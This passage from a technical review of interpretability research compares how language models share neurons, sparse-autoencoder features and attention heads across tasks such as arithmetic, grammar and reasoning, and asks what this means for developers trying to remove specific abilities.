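| Maths, logic and code | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

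Language is the most separate of the four. Ablating the neurons for a language task barely affected reasoning, and vice versa. Social reasoning is the least clear case. Ablating the neurons for one social task lowered performance on the other social tasks by only 7.9 points, which was not statistically different from the cross-domain losses in either direction.

Ablating the neurons for one task in the maths, logic and code domain lowered accuracy on the domain's other tasks by 32 points on average. A developer who removed one kind of calculation this way would probably also remove some of the model's other calculation or logic abilities.

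### What happens with other ablations and cutoffs

The 25.9-point loss comes from other-input ablation, which substitutes values from a prompt with a different answer. This removes the correct information and adds information that favours a wrong answer. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, with mean and zero ablation. The loss within maths, logic and code fell from 32.9 points to 8.0 with mean ablation and 6.2 with zero ablation. For physical reasoning, it fell from 14.9 points to 1.8 and 3.7, respectively.

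The damage still fell mostly on the targeted domain, with losses of 0.3 to 1.3 points on other domains. But deleting an ability is more like zeroing its neurons than giving them the values from another problem, and zeroing them left most of the related abilities intact. The paper also omits the result a developer would care about most, which is how much a task loses when its own neurons are ablated, because that would not test whether tasks share neurons.

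A developer could ablate more neurons, but the side effects grow faster than the intended effect. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B with other-input ablation.

| Neurons ablated per task | Loss on the domain's other tasks | Loss on other domains' tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Between the first row and the last, the loss within the domain roughly triples and the loss elsewhere grows fourteenfold. The overlap between tasks also becomes less specific to the domain. At the 5% cutoff, tasks overlapped by 14.1% within a domain and 10.2% across domains, so the ratio of the two fell from more than four to 1.4. Larger sets overlap more by chance, but chance would produce an overlap of only about 2.6% at this size. The neurons that matter most for a task are therefore fairly specific to its domain, while those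 that matter a little are widely shared.

This trade-off also shows up in ordinary text. Qwen2.5-32B answered a question about how a rubber band changes after several days in a hot car, each time with the top 5% of one domain's neurons set to zero. Without the language neurons, it got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. Without the physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote fluently but drew wrong conclusions. This is only one example, but it is what we would expect if the two abilities used separate neurons.

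### Could the prompts explain the groups?

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words and formats. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template of two solved examples followed by a third case, and three of the social tasks use a similar one. The neurons might therefore reflect the kind of prompt rather than the kind of reasoning.

Han and colleagues tested this by grouping the tasks by prompt similarity alone. The best of four similarity measures, a model that represents the meaning of sentences as vectors, produced groups with an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, half that of the neuron-based groups. In a regression that controlled for prompt similarity, tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons. The coefficient for this effect was 0.14 with the sentence vectors and between 0.38 and 0.47 with the three cruder measures, so similar prompts probably explain part of the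 grouping. None of the four measures is designed to capture a prompt's layout, which makes the shared template harder to rule out.

GPT-2 Small served as a second check. If the groups came from the prompts, they should appear in any model, including one that can't do the tasks. GPT-2 chose correctly on both prompts of a pair 77% of the time for language, but 3% for maths, logic and code, 5% for physical reasoning and 9% for social reasoning. Random guessing would give 25%. GPT-2 scored below chance outside language because it usually preferred the same answer to both prompts.

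In GPT-2, the neurons for tasks in the same domain still overlapped 2.67 times as much as those for tasks in different domains. When the team left out the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57, on the edge of statistical significance, while leaving out any other domain did not weaken the effect. The only clear group in GPT-2 is therefore the one for language, the domain it can handle, which suggests that the groups in the larger models reflect what those models can do.

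GPT-2 differs less from the large models than the paper's wording implies. Han and colleagues call its effect an order of magnitude weaker than in any large model, but its ratio is 2.67, compared with 3.5 in two of the large models, and its standardised effect size is 0.37, compared with at least 0.68. GPT-2 is also hundreds of times smaller and was not trained to follow instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate any one factor.

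### Grammar tasks that share few connections

Other researchers have looked for a single group of language circuits, with less clear-cut results. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared two kinds of skill in five base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* Formal skills concern getting the form of language right, such as matching "keys" with "are" or forming the plural of an invented word like "trult". Functional skills use language to do something else, such as tracking which object is in which box, finishing the Matthew-and-Robert sentence, or naming a country's capital.

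Their circuits consist of connections between components rather than neurons. For each task, they ranked the connections by estimated effect and took the smallest set of top connections that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. They measured this recovery as faithfulness:

F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

Here m is the full model's score on the task, and m₀ is its score on the contrast prompts, where a different answer is right. To get m_C, the researchers ran the model on the original prompts but gave every connection outside the circuit its value from the contrast prompt. If F is 1, the circuit alone does as well as the full model.

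The circuits were small, from 0.71% of the model's connections for subject-verb agreement to 3.0% for the colour task. The median Jaccard overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal task and a functional one. Nearly all the overlaps were above chance, which would give about 0.015 even for two of the larger circuits. But the formal tasks overlapped only slightly more with each other than with the functional tasks, so they don't appear to rely on one common set of connections.

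Some functional tasks overlapped more. The name task, the colour task and tracking objects in boxes had an average overlap of 0.27, which agrees with Merullo and colleagues' finding that names and colours share a circuit in GPT-2 Medium. The highest overlap, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to. These two tasks test the same facts in opposite directions, but more than half of the connections in the two circuits combined belonged to only one of them. Removing the circuit for one direction might therefore leave some of the ability in the other direction intact, although the experiments did not test this.

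Hanna and colleagues also ran each task's circuit on the other tasks, a test they call cross-task faithfulness. By this measure, the formal tasks did form a group. The median was 0.11 for formal circuits on other formal tasks and 0.14 for functional circuits on other functional tasks, compared with 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other between the two kinds. A clustering algorithm put all five formal tasks together, and the separation was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or from single entries in the components' output vectors.

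The two measures can disagree because Jaccard overlap counts every connection equally, while cross-task faithfulness gives more weight to the connections that matter most. Two grammar circuits may share only a few connections, but those few may account for much of the performance. Hanna and colleagues conclude in the journal version that formal tasks share mechanisms "even if not all mechanisms are strictly necessary for all formal tasks". The absolute figures are still low. A median of 0.11 means a typical grammar circuit recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another grammar task.

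The result conflicts with Han and colleagues' survey of 46 tasks, in which language tasks overlapped ten times as much with each other as with the rest. Part of the difference may come from the choice of tasks. Three of the survey's eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with a word like "this" or "these", so they are nearly the same task, while the five formal tasks in the smaller study are more varied. The studies also used models that differ in size and training. Han and colleagues also scored only MLP neurons at the last token, whereas connections between components can carry information from any position.

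### Arithmetic in digits, words and code

Researchers have compared circuits most closely for arithmetic, because they can write the same calculation in many ways and check the answer exactly. De Varda and colleagues compared sums written in digits with sums written in words, and linked use of the digit neurons to correct answers.

To test whether the link is causal, the team gave each model a sum in words with its signs flipped, such as "forty-four minus twenty-two" instead of "forty-four plus twenty-two". They then set the digit neurons to their activations from the original sum and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards the original answer. This tended to work best on sums the model could solve. The correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, and statistically significant in 32. It was much weaker for random neurons from the same layers.

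The results for digit neurons depend heavily on the examples used to find them. In Llama-3.1-8B, neurons traced on digit sums the model solved correctly predicted its success on sums in words, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.38. For neurons traced on digit sums it got wrong, the correlations were between −0.05 and 0.11. When the share of correct answers was held equal, the neurons for any format predicted success in every other, as one would expect if all the formats use some common neurons to different degrees.

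The model's uncertainty about its first answer token, a simpler signal than the digit neurons, often predicts correctness better. In Spanish, it accounted for 20.4% of the variation in correctness, compared with 5.3% for the digit neurons. In English, the two were about equal. De Varda and colleagues also caution that two formats can use the same neurons without using the same procedure.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked for neurons that Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters use whether the same calculation is written as a symbolic expression, Python code or a word problem. For each format, they used attribution patching to shortlist 2,000 neurons in each later layer, ranked these again with exact patching, and compared the top neurons across formats. The overlap was highest when they kept the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer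 and fell as they added more.

Then they tested these shared neurons by setting all the other neurons in the later MLP blocks to their average values. When the comparison covered 100 to 500 neurons per layer, the shared ones were enough to bring performance on addition and subtraction close to the full model's. In a second test, they ablated only the shared neurons, and performance fell quickly in every format. Ablating random sets of the same size had little effect. Both tests left the earlier layers and all the attention heads intact, so they show only which neurons are needed in the late MLP blocks, and a complete arithmetic circuit would have to include more.

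This kind of sharing is useful to a developer who wants to remove all arithmetic, since one set of neurons would cover several ways of asking. It makes removing only part of arithmetic harder, because removing these neurons to target symbolic sums will also damage word problems and code.

Naganna and colleagues studied calculations that a model solved in one format but failed in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. In Llama-3-8B, copying about 50 neurons per layer from code or word problems to symbolic expressions corrected more than 97% of the wrong answers for addition and subtraction. Copying corrected 80% to 85% for multiplication, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from wrong activity in a shared circuit, not from the use of a different circuit.

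That conclusion may be too strong, because the model had already computed the answer in the successful run. A simple classifier could read the answer from the last token's activations from layer 19 onwards, and many of the shared neurons respond to properties of the result, such as its digits or its remainder after division. Copying these neurons' activations may simply transfer the finished answer. The experiment shows that these neurons express an answer in much the same way whatever the format, but the original failure could have happened earlier, for example when the model was working out which numbers to add.

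The shared neurons also don't behave in exactly the same way in each format. Earlier work found that many arithmetic neurons follow simple rules, such as activating when the result is in a certain range. Naganna and colleagues labelled each shared neuron with the kinds of rule it follows. Averaged over the four operations, only 30.6% had exactly the same labels in all three formats. Addition was the most consistent at 53.9%, and the others were between 20% and 25%. The labels for any two formats had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.75, so most neurons kept some of their rules when the format changed.

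### Separating calculation from language

Sums written in words involve both language and arithmetic, so they are useful for testing whether the two use different circuits. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) used ten tasks that vary the wording and the required ability separately. They tested five models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 prompt pairs per task. Like Hanna and colleagues, they built circuits from connections and measured both overlap and cross-task faithfulness. They repeated the analysis with three different rules for how many connections to include.

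One comparison tested the same arithmetic in digits and in words. The model calculated "2 * 1 + 3" in one task and "two times one plus three" in the other, and answered in the same form as the question. The two circuits were similar, so the vocabulary doesn't determine the circuit.

Another comparison tests two abilities on the same expression, with the model either calculating "2 * 1 + 3" or writing it out in words. The circuits differed, but in the main experiments the team scored only the first token of each answer. To start writing out the expression, the model only has to produce "two", which is much easier than calculating and may not require it to process the rest of the expression.

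Some linguists have argued that sentences and arithmetic expressions have a similar nested structure, so the third comparison tests whether models use one circuit to analyse both. In "6 + 2 * 5", the multiplication forms the innermost group. In "many students study", the innermost group is "many students", whereas in "students often study" it is "often study". Kisako and colleagues asked the models to identify the innermost group in expressions and the main word of that group in sentences. The circuits for one task did not support the other, even though both require similar analysis.

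These controls address the worry that domains seem separate only because their prompts look different. Across the ten tasks, domain (linguistic or arithmetic) explained circuit similarity better than shared vocabulary or similar syntax did. Kisako and colleagues say that models may process the two kinds of information in largely separate circuits. Their caution is appropriate because a circuit can fail on another task if it lacks one necessary step, even if it contains several others that both tasks use.

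### Why whole components look shared when neurons don't

These surveys are compatible with Li and Subramani's finding that circuits of heads and MLP blocks are not specific to their tasks. Hanna and colleagues found every MLP block in every circuit, and most of the connections common to all their circuits ran from one MLP block to another. These connections span the full depth of the models, so they can't all belong to an early stage that only processes the input text. When the team removed the common connections, the circuits shrank to half their size or less, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

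Han and colleagues found that the neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, but that each domain used mostly different ones. This suggests that ablating a whole block in those layers would affect all four domains, while ablating the right neurons within it could affect mainly one. Language tasks also used many neurons in early layers, which the other domains hardly used.

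Contrast prompts may make abilities appear to share fewer neurons than they do. In attribution patching, a neuron that activates equally on "86 + 15" and "86 + 16" scores zero, however much the model needs it. The scores pick out neurons that help distinguish one answer from another, but miss many that recognise the prompt as a sum or keep the text grammatical. Ablating only the high-scoring neurons may damage other abilities less than a real removal method would, since such a method may change any weight that helps produce the unwanted answers.

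Because the scores are added up over all of a task's examples, a neuron can reach the top 0.1% by mattering a great deal for a few examples or a little for all of them. Li and Subramani found that neuron circuits vary a lot from one example to the next, so a fixed list for the whole task may leave out many neurons that individual answers depend on. That would help explain why zeroing the listed neurons did so little damage.

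The tasks are also narrow. Nearly all have short answers that a model can choose in one step, and the researchers kept only tasks or examples that the models handled well. None of the surveys covers an ability that a developer would have a safety reason to remove, such as finding security flaws in software or planning the synthesis of a dangerous chemical. Such abilities probably combine factual knowledge, code and several kinds of reasoning, and could draw on neurons from more than one of the four domains. The average cross-domain loss of 2.5 points was measured on short sums and grammar questions, so it is weak evidence of how much damage removing one of these abilities would do.

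## Following a single feature across tasks

A polysemantic neuron responds to unrelated things, so two abilities can share neurons without sharing any operation. Researchers who want to follow one operation across tasks therefore track features instead of neurons.

### Two features in two neurons

Suppose a model represents feature A as activations of (0.8, 0.6) on two neurons, and feature B as (0.8, −0.6). We can measure how much of a feature is present by multiplying the activations by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the results. When only A is present, the measurement for A is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.

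A developer who wants to remove A might ablate neuron 1, which A uses most. A's activations become (0, 0.6), and its signal falls to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, or 36% of its original strength. B's activations become (0, −0.6), and its signal also falls to 36%, so the two abilities look impossible to separate.

The developer could instead project out A, which means subtracting whatever part of the activations lies along A's direction. A and B overlap by 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28, so B becomes:

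(0.8, −0.6) − 0.28 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.576, −0.768)

B's signal is now 0.576 × 0.8 + 0.768 × 0.6 ≈ 0.92, while A's is zero, even though both abilities use the same two neurons. The 8% that B lost is the square of the overlap between the two directions, so B would have lost nothing if they had been perpendicular.

With a third feature, C = (0, 1), the two neurons represent three features in superposition. Projecting out A then leaves C with only 64% of its signal. Also, B + 1.2 × C = (0.8, 0.6), which equals A, so a text that contains B and C in those amounts produces the same activations as a text that contains A. No calculation on these two neurons can tell the two texts apart for certain, but if features are sparse, A alone is a likelier explanation than B and C together.

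### Learning a dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder relies on the same reasoning to break a model's activations into features:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here x is the model's activations at one token, each v is the fixed direction of one feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. The constant b is the same for every text, and ε is the part the autoencoder does not reconstruct. Training reduces the error while penalising the sum of the f values. In the example above, representing (0.8, 0.6) as A gives a penalty of 1 and representing it as B plus C gives a penalty of 2.2, so the penalty favours A.

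To ablate a feature, a researcher subtracts f × v, the feature's activation times its direction. This can do less damage than projecting out the direction everywhere. On a text that contains only B, the signal along A is 0.28, and an autoencoder can learn to treat such a weak signal as zero. Ablating A then leaves B at 100%.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, an open model with 70 million parameters. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the activations have dimensions, and its reconstruction error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance.

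A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in the network, but not how an MLP block turns one set of features into another. That step is hard to trace because a feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda addressed this problem with a transcoder, a wider layer trained to predict an MLP block's output from its input while keeping few of its units active. Each unit is therefore a feature that takes part in the computation.

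Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea at Anthropic. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the output of the MLP block in that layer and in every later one:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) · a(k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ

The first line computes the feature activations a at layer ℓ from the residual stream x. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The second line predicts the MLP output ŷ by summing the contributions of features from this layer and all earlier ones. The matrices W_enc and W_dec hold what each feature reads and writes, respectively.

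The team's largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features, with about 235 active at each token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. The team also entirely replaced the MLP blocks of an 18-layer research model with a dictionary of 10 million features. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest cases.

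### Linking features into a graph

An attribution graph traces how features lead to one answer on one prompt. The researchers first add the transcoder's errors back in, so that its output on this prompt exactly matches the original model's. They also freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors that normalise the stream at the values from the original run. Each feature's input is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts:

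contribution of s to t = a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of feature s, and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection from s to t through the frozen network. If a_s is 2 and w(s→t) is 0.3, s contributes 0.6 towards t's threshold. The nodes of the graph are the active features, the tokens, the errors and the possible outputs. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. The researchers then group features with related meanings by hand.

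The attribution graph describes a replacement model, so the researchers have to test it on the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features that promote naming a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

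Ameisen and colleagues ablated many individual features and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the graph's predicted influence of one feature on another and the measured effect. The predictions were reasonably good one layer after an intervention but much worse over many layers. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, so they show that a model can reuse a feature, but not how often this happens.

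### An addition feature outside arithmetic

Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, and another works out its last digit. The second path includes what Ameisen and colleagues call a lookup-table feature, which is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and which promotes answers ending in 5. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98, which is still about the right size but has the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92, so they warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

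Lindsey and colleagues then looked through ordinary text for other places where the lookup-table feature was active. Many of them contained no explicit sum:

- In a table of astronomical observations, one period began at minute 6, and earlier periods had lasted 38 to 39 minutes. The next number was the minute at which the period ended, 45.
- In a table of business costs that rose by about $9,000 a row, the last complete entry was $26,880 and the next was $35,820. In thousands, that is roughly 26 + 9 = 35.
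- In a list of scientific references, the text gave volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* and the year came next. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995.

The team traced the graph for the journal reference and found five features they recognised from plain sums. These features combined with others for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. When the team replaced the lookup-table feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected from the feature's role in sums.

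This is better evidence of a shared computation than finding the same attention head in two circuits, because the team predicted what the output would change to. But they tried the swap on only one reference, and for the two tables the only evidence is that the feature was active.

The model can also use the same feature's result in different ways. On the programming line "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which Haiku completes correctly with 27, the features for 4 + 5 push towards the answer 9. When other features mark the expression as having a further step, the features for 4 + 5 also activate later features that use 9 as an intermediate result.

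A developer who deleted the lookup-table features to stop a model from doing sums would therefore probably also damage its handling of tables and references. The model must also work out that a sum is needed and which numbers to add, and this step may differ between a reference list and a spreadsheet. This step would be a better target for removing one use of addition while keeping the others. Lindsey and colleagues leave how the model performs it to future work.

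### One circuit in three languages

The team also asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and the three graphs had much the same shape. Features for antonyms and smallness that were active in all three languages led to features for largeness, while separate features tracked the language and helped select "large", "grand" or the Chinese equivalent. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. A feature can therefore be active in every language but matter much less in one of them.

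The researchers tested the three ingredients of the answer separately:

1. *The operation.* They suppressed the antonym features and inserted synonym features from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question.
2. *The word.* They replaced the features for size with features for heat, again from an English prompt, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
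3. *The language.* They replaced the features that track the language, and the model gave the same answer in a different one.

In the first swap, the researchers set the synonym features to six times their usual activation, and it began to work at about four times in all three languages. Because the swap needed activations so far above normal, part of the operation may lie outside the features they identified. But the result is still good evidence that the three languages share the operation, because an arbitrary change would be unlikely to produce a suitable synonym in French and Chinese using features found in English.

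To see how general this is, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics with French and Chinese translations. They measured the Jaccard overlap between the features active in the two versions, for each pair of languages and each layer, and compared it with the overlap for unrelated paragraphs. Features near the start and end of the model were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle were much less so. Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between Chinese and the two European languages, which use a different script.

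This comparison suggests that larger models reuse features more, but it covers only two models, and differences between their separate feature dictionaries could account for some of the gap. The measure also counts active features whether or not they affect the output. Even in Haiku, the multilingual features push more directly towards English words than towards words in other languages.

Sharing between languages mostly helps a developer who wants to remove an ability, because deleting the shared features behind it in English should also weaken it in French and Chinese. But fewer than half of the shared features appeared in all three graphs, so a developer who worked only from English graphs could miss features that matter more in Chinese.

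### Removing features by hand

Marks and colleagues tested whether removing chosen features can change what a model relies on. In Pythia-70M, they found that fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance on matching subjects with verbs, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. Removing a few features destroyed the ability, while destroying it by removing neurons took hundreds of them. The feature circuits for phrases like "the secretaries near the cars" and "the athlete that the managers like" overlapped significantly, but the circuits for simpler sentences shared less with them.

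In the removal experiment, the team trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. The researchers found a circuit of 67 features behind its decisions and looked at the texts that activated each one. They judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, including features that promote words associated with women, and ablated them.

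The table shows accuracy in per cent on balanced data, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Gender accuracy measures how well the classifier's output predicts gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives the accuracy for the combination of gender and profession with the lowest score.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
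| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features removed using the balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons removed using the balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on the balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The researchers chose the features without any data that separated gender from profession, and still did as well as or better than a method that had such data. Removing neurons worked less well, even with such data. The two-neuron example would lead one to expect this, because removing a neuron takes away part of everything it represents. The comparison is a little unfair to neurons, however, because information about gender may be spread over far more than 55 of them. A larger set might have removed that information more fully, along with more of the other information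 those neurons represent.

The experiment is far from removing an ability from a language model. The team removed a signal that one simple classifier relied on, in a very small model, and measured only that classifier's accuracy. They didn't check whether the edited model still handled pronouns or wrote normal text, and a real removal has to pass both kinds of test. In a dictionary of 30 million features, nobody could inspect every relevant one by hand.

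### Features that split or absorb one another

The amount of reuse a researcher finds depends on the dictionary. In feature splitting, a dictionary contains several narrow features where the researcher expected one general feature. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and features seemed to become narrower as the dictionary grew. Two tasks could therefore use the same mechanism without sharing a feature, which is why Lindsey and colleagues describe the reuse they measure as a lower bound.

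In feature absorption, a narrow feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs that the general one would be expected to cover. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for U.S. cities that excludes New York and Los Angeles because those two have their own features. A developer who ablated the general feature would miss these exceptions. If the general feature represented dangerous knowledge instead of cities, the exceptions could be the best-known and most useful cases.

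Splitting may also explain why Li and Subramani, in the most direct 2026 test, found that few features recurred across a task's examples. They kept only features that ranked highly in at least half of a task's examples. A lookup-table feature like Haiku's would matter for only about 2% of random sums, because 2 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits are a 6 with a 9, in either order. Such a feature could recur across sums, tables and references and still never enter the circuit for addition.

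If each pair of final digits has its own feature, a developer would need to find 55 features to remove this one step of addition. Dictionary features can make a removal more precise, but if the developer missed some, the model would still be able to do part of the step.

Another approach avoids the need for a dictionary by training a model whose own parts are easier to interpret. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces about 98% or 99% of the weights to zero. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set single weights to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule to describe those places. In one case, they clustered around words such as "called" and "shouted". A weight passed if, on new text, restoring it only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of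 the damage and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%.

In two sparse models, 15.0% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights passed reliably, compared with 1.5% in an ordinary model with the same architecture as one of the sparse ones and 0.4% in Pythia-70M. Single weights are therefore poor units in ordinary models and somewhat better ones in sparse models, although most failed even there. The experiment didn't test whether several tasks use the same weight or whether sparse models are easier to edit.

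### Shared labels and missing causes

Cases that look like one behaviour can have different causes. Marks and colleagues automatically grouped texts by how Pythia-70M processes them, and one group consisted of places where the next word was "to". The circuit for that group contained two separate mechanisms. One feature promoted "to" after words that take an infinitive, and another promoted it after the object of a verb or preposition. Removing only one would leave part of the behaviour in place.

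Researchers can also mislabel features. When Ameisen and colleagues first looked at the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 in ordinary text, they thought it represented sums ending in 5. They could correct the mistake because they could test the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can list every request for dangerous information, so similar mistakes there would be harder to find. Even a correct label can leave out details that matter in other tasks. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph is active on text about the state's law and government, which hardly matters for naming its capital but would matter a great deal in a legal question.

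The features don't capture all of the computation. What they miss enters the graph as error nodes, which have no explanation and no inputs. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled capital letters and spelling. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the team couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. This is a serious gap for safety work, because unusual inputs are where a developer most needs to know whether an ability is still there.

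The graphs also leave out how the model decides where to attend, because the method freezes the attention patterns. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". Its graph links the first "Sally" directly to the answer but doesn't show how the model matches the two occurrences of "Aunt". Induction heads do this matching, so an attribution graph misses the best-studied shared subskill in language models. Researchers have to examine an attention head itself to find out whether it does the same thing in two tasks.

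## Checking whether a shared head does the same work in each task

An attention head's weights are fixed, but what it does depends on the prompt because it computes its queries, keys and values from the residual stream. A head that appears in the circuits for two tasks may therefore do different things in each. Researchers can check by comparing what the head reads, what it writes, and how its output affects later layers in the two tasks.

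The answer also depends on how researchers describe the head's work. A mover head that copies "Matthew" in one task and "black" in another does the same work in both if they describe it as "copy the attended word", but not if they describe it as "copy a name".

### The same facts with a different question

Two tasks usually differ in wording as well as in what they ask, so a change in a head's behaviour could come from either. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) reduces this problem by keeping the facts fixed and changing only the question. Each prompt states whether each of three arrows, A→B, B→C and A→C, is present in a small diagram. One question asks whether A→B and B→C are both present, so that a path leads from A to C through B. The other asks whether A→C is present. If only A→B and B→C are present, the first answer is true and the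 second is false.

They tested five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters: Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and two Falcon-H1 models. In each they chose three attention heads, labelled H1 to H3 in order of depth, and one later point in the residual stream. To measure a head's influence on a later site, they pushed its output up and down along a fixed direction:

influence = (z⁺ − z⁻) / 2δ

Here δ is the size of the push, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the later site's activations after the upward and downward pushes, measured along its own fixed direction.

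The heads' influence changed with the question in all five models. In the smaller Falcon model, H1 received the same facts for both questions, but its influence on H3 rose from 0.011 for the path question to 0.024 for the direct one, while its influence on the residual stream fell from 0.045 to 0.035.

Mohapatra and Bassett also claim that the pattern of influence changes more between tasks than the pattern of importance, which is how much mean-ablating each part lowers the right answer's lead. This claim is weaker. The residual-stream site makes up at least 97.8% of the importance pattern's squared length, so that pattern can hardly change direction. Among the three heads alone, influence changed more than importance in two models and less in the other two, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

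### Changing the task inside the model

In Gemma and Qwen, the researchers then changed the task without changing the text. The prompt numbered the facts and asked "Is the edge in Fact 1 present?" or the same question about Fact 2. The edit had three steps:

1. Run both questions on reference prompts in which the two facts are both present or both absent, so the right answer is the same for either question.
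2. Average the difference between the two runs in the residual stream just before layer 12, from the fact number in the question to the end of the prompt.
3. Add this difference to the stream on a new prompt that asks about Fact 1. To switch the other way, subtract it from a prompt about Fact 2.

Both models switched to the other fact's answer on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed, and stayed correct on all 512 where the answers were the same. Random edits of the same size changed no answers.

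The team measured what each head responds to by flipping one fact between absent and present and recording the squared change in the head's output at the last token. The table shows the results when the written question was about Fact 1.

| Head | Response to Fact 1, before → after the edit | Response to Fact 2, before → after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma H2 | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 |
| Gemma H3 | 16.4 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 16.7 |
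| Qwen H2 | 23.4 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 22.7 |
| Qwen H3 | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 |

After the edit, the heads responded to Fact 2 about as strongly as they had to Fact 1 before it. Mohapatra and Bassett describe this as a change in the heads' roles, but it could also come from a head that does the same thing with whichever fact the question selects. Even a head that only helps write "true" or "false" would respond to the fact that decides the answer. Most heads in the later layers shifted in the same way, which suggests that many of them receive the selected fact or the answer from earlier layers.

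Neither H2 nor H3 alone accounted for the switch. When the researchers restored either head's output from the unedited run, they undid between 0.6% and 1.6% of the edit's effect on the answer.

### Predicting what a head's output will do

The team also asked whether knowing the task helps to predict how a change in H2 affects H3. They pushed H2's output along two directions, recorded how H3's output changed, and built a linear response map:

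M = ½ Σ bₖaₖᵀ / ‖aₖ‖², summed over the two directions k

Here aₖ is the difference in H2's output between the upward and downward pushes, and bₖ is the resulting difference in H3's output. If there is only one direction and the outputs are single numbers rather than vectors, a 2-unit change in H2 that moves H3 by 1 gives a map of 0.5. This map predicts that a 3-unit change in H2 will move H3 by 1.5.

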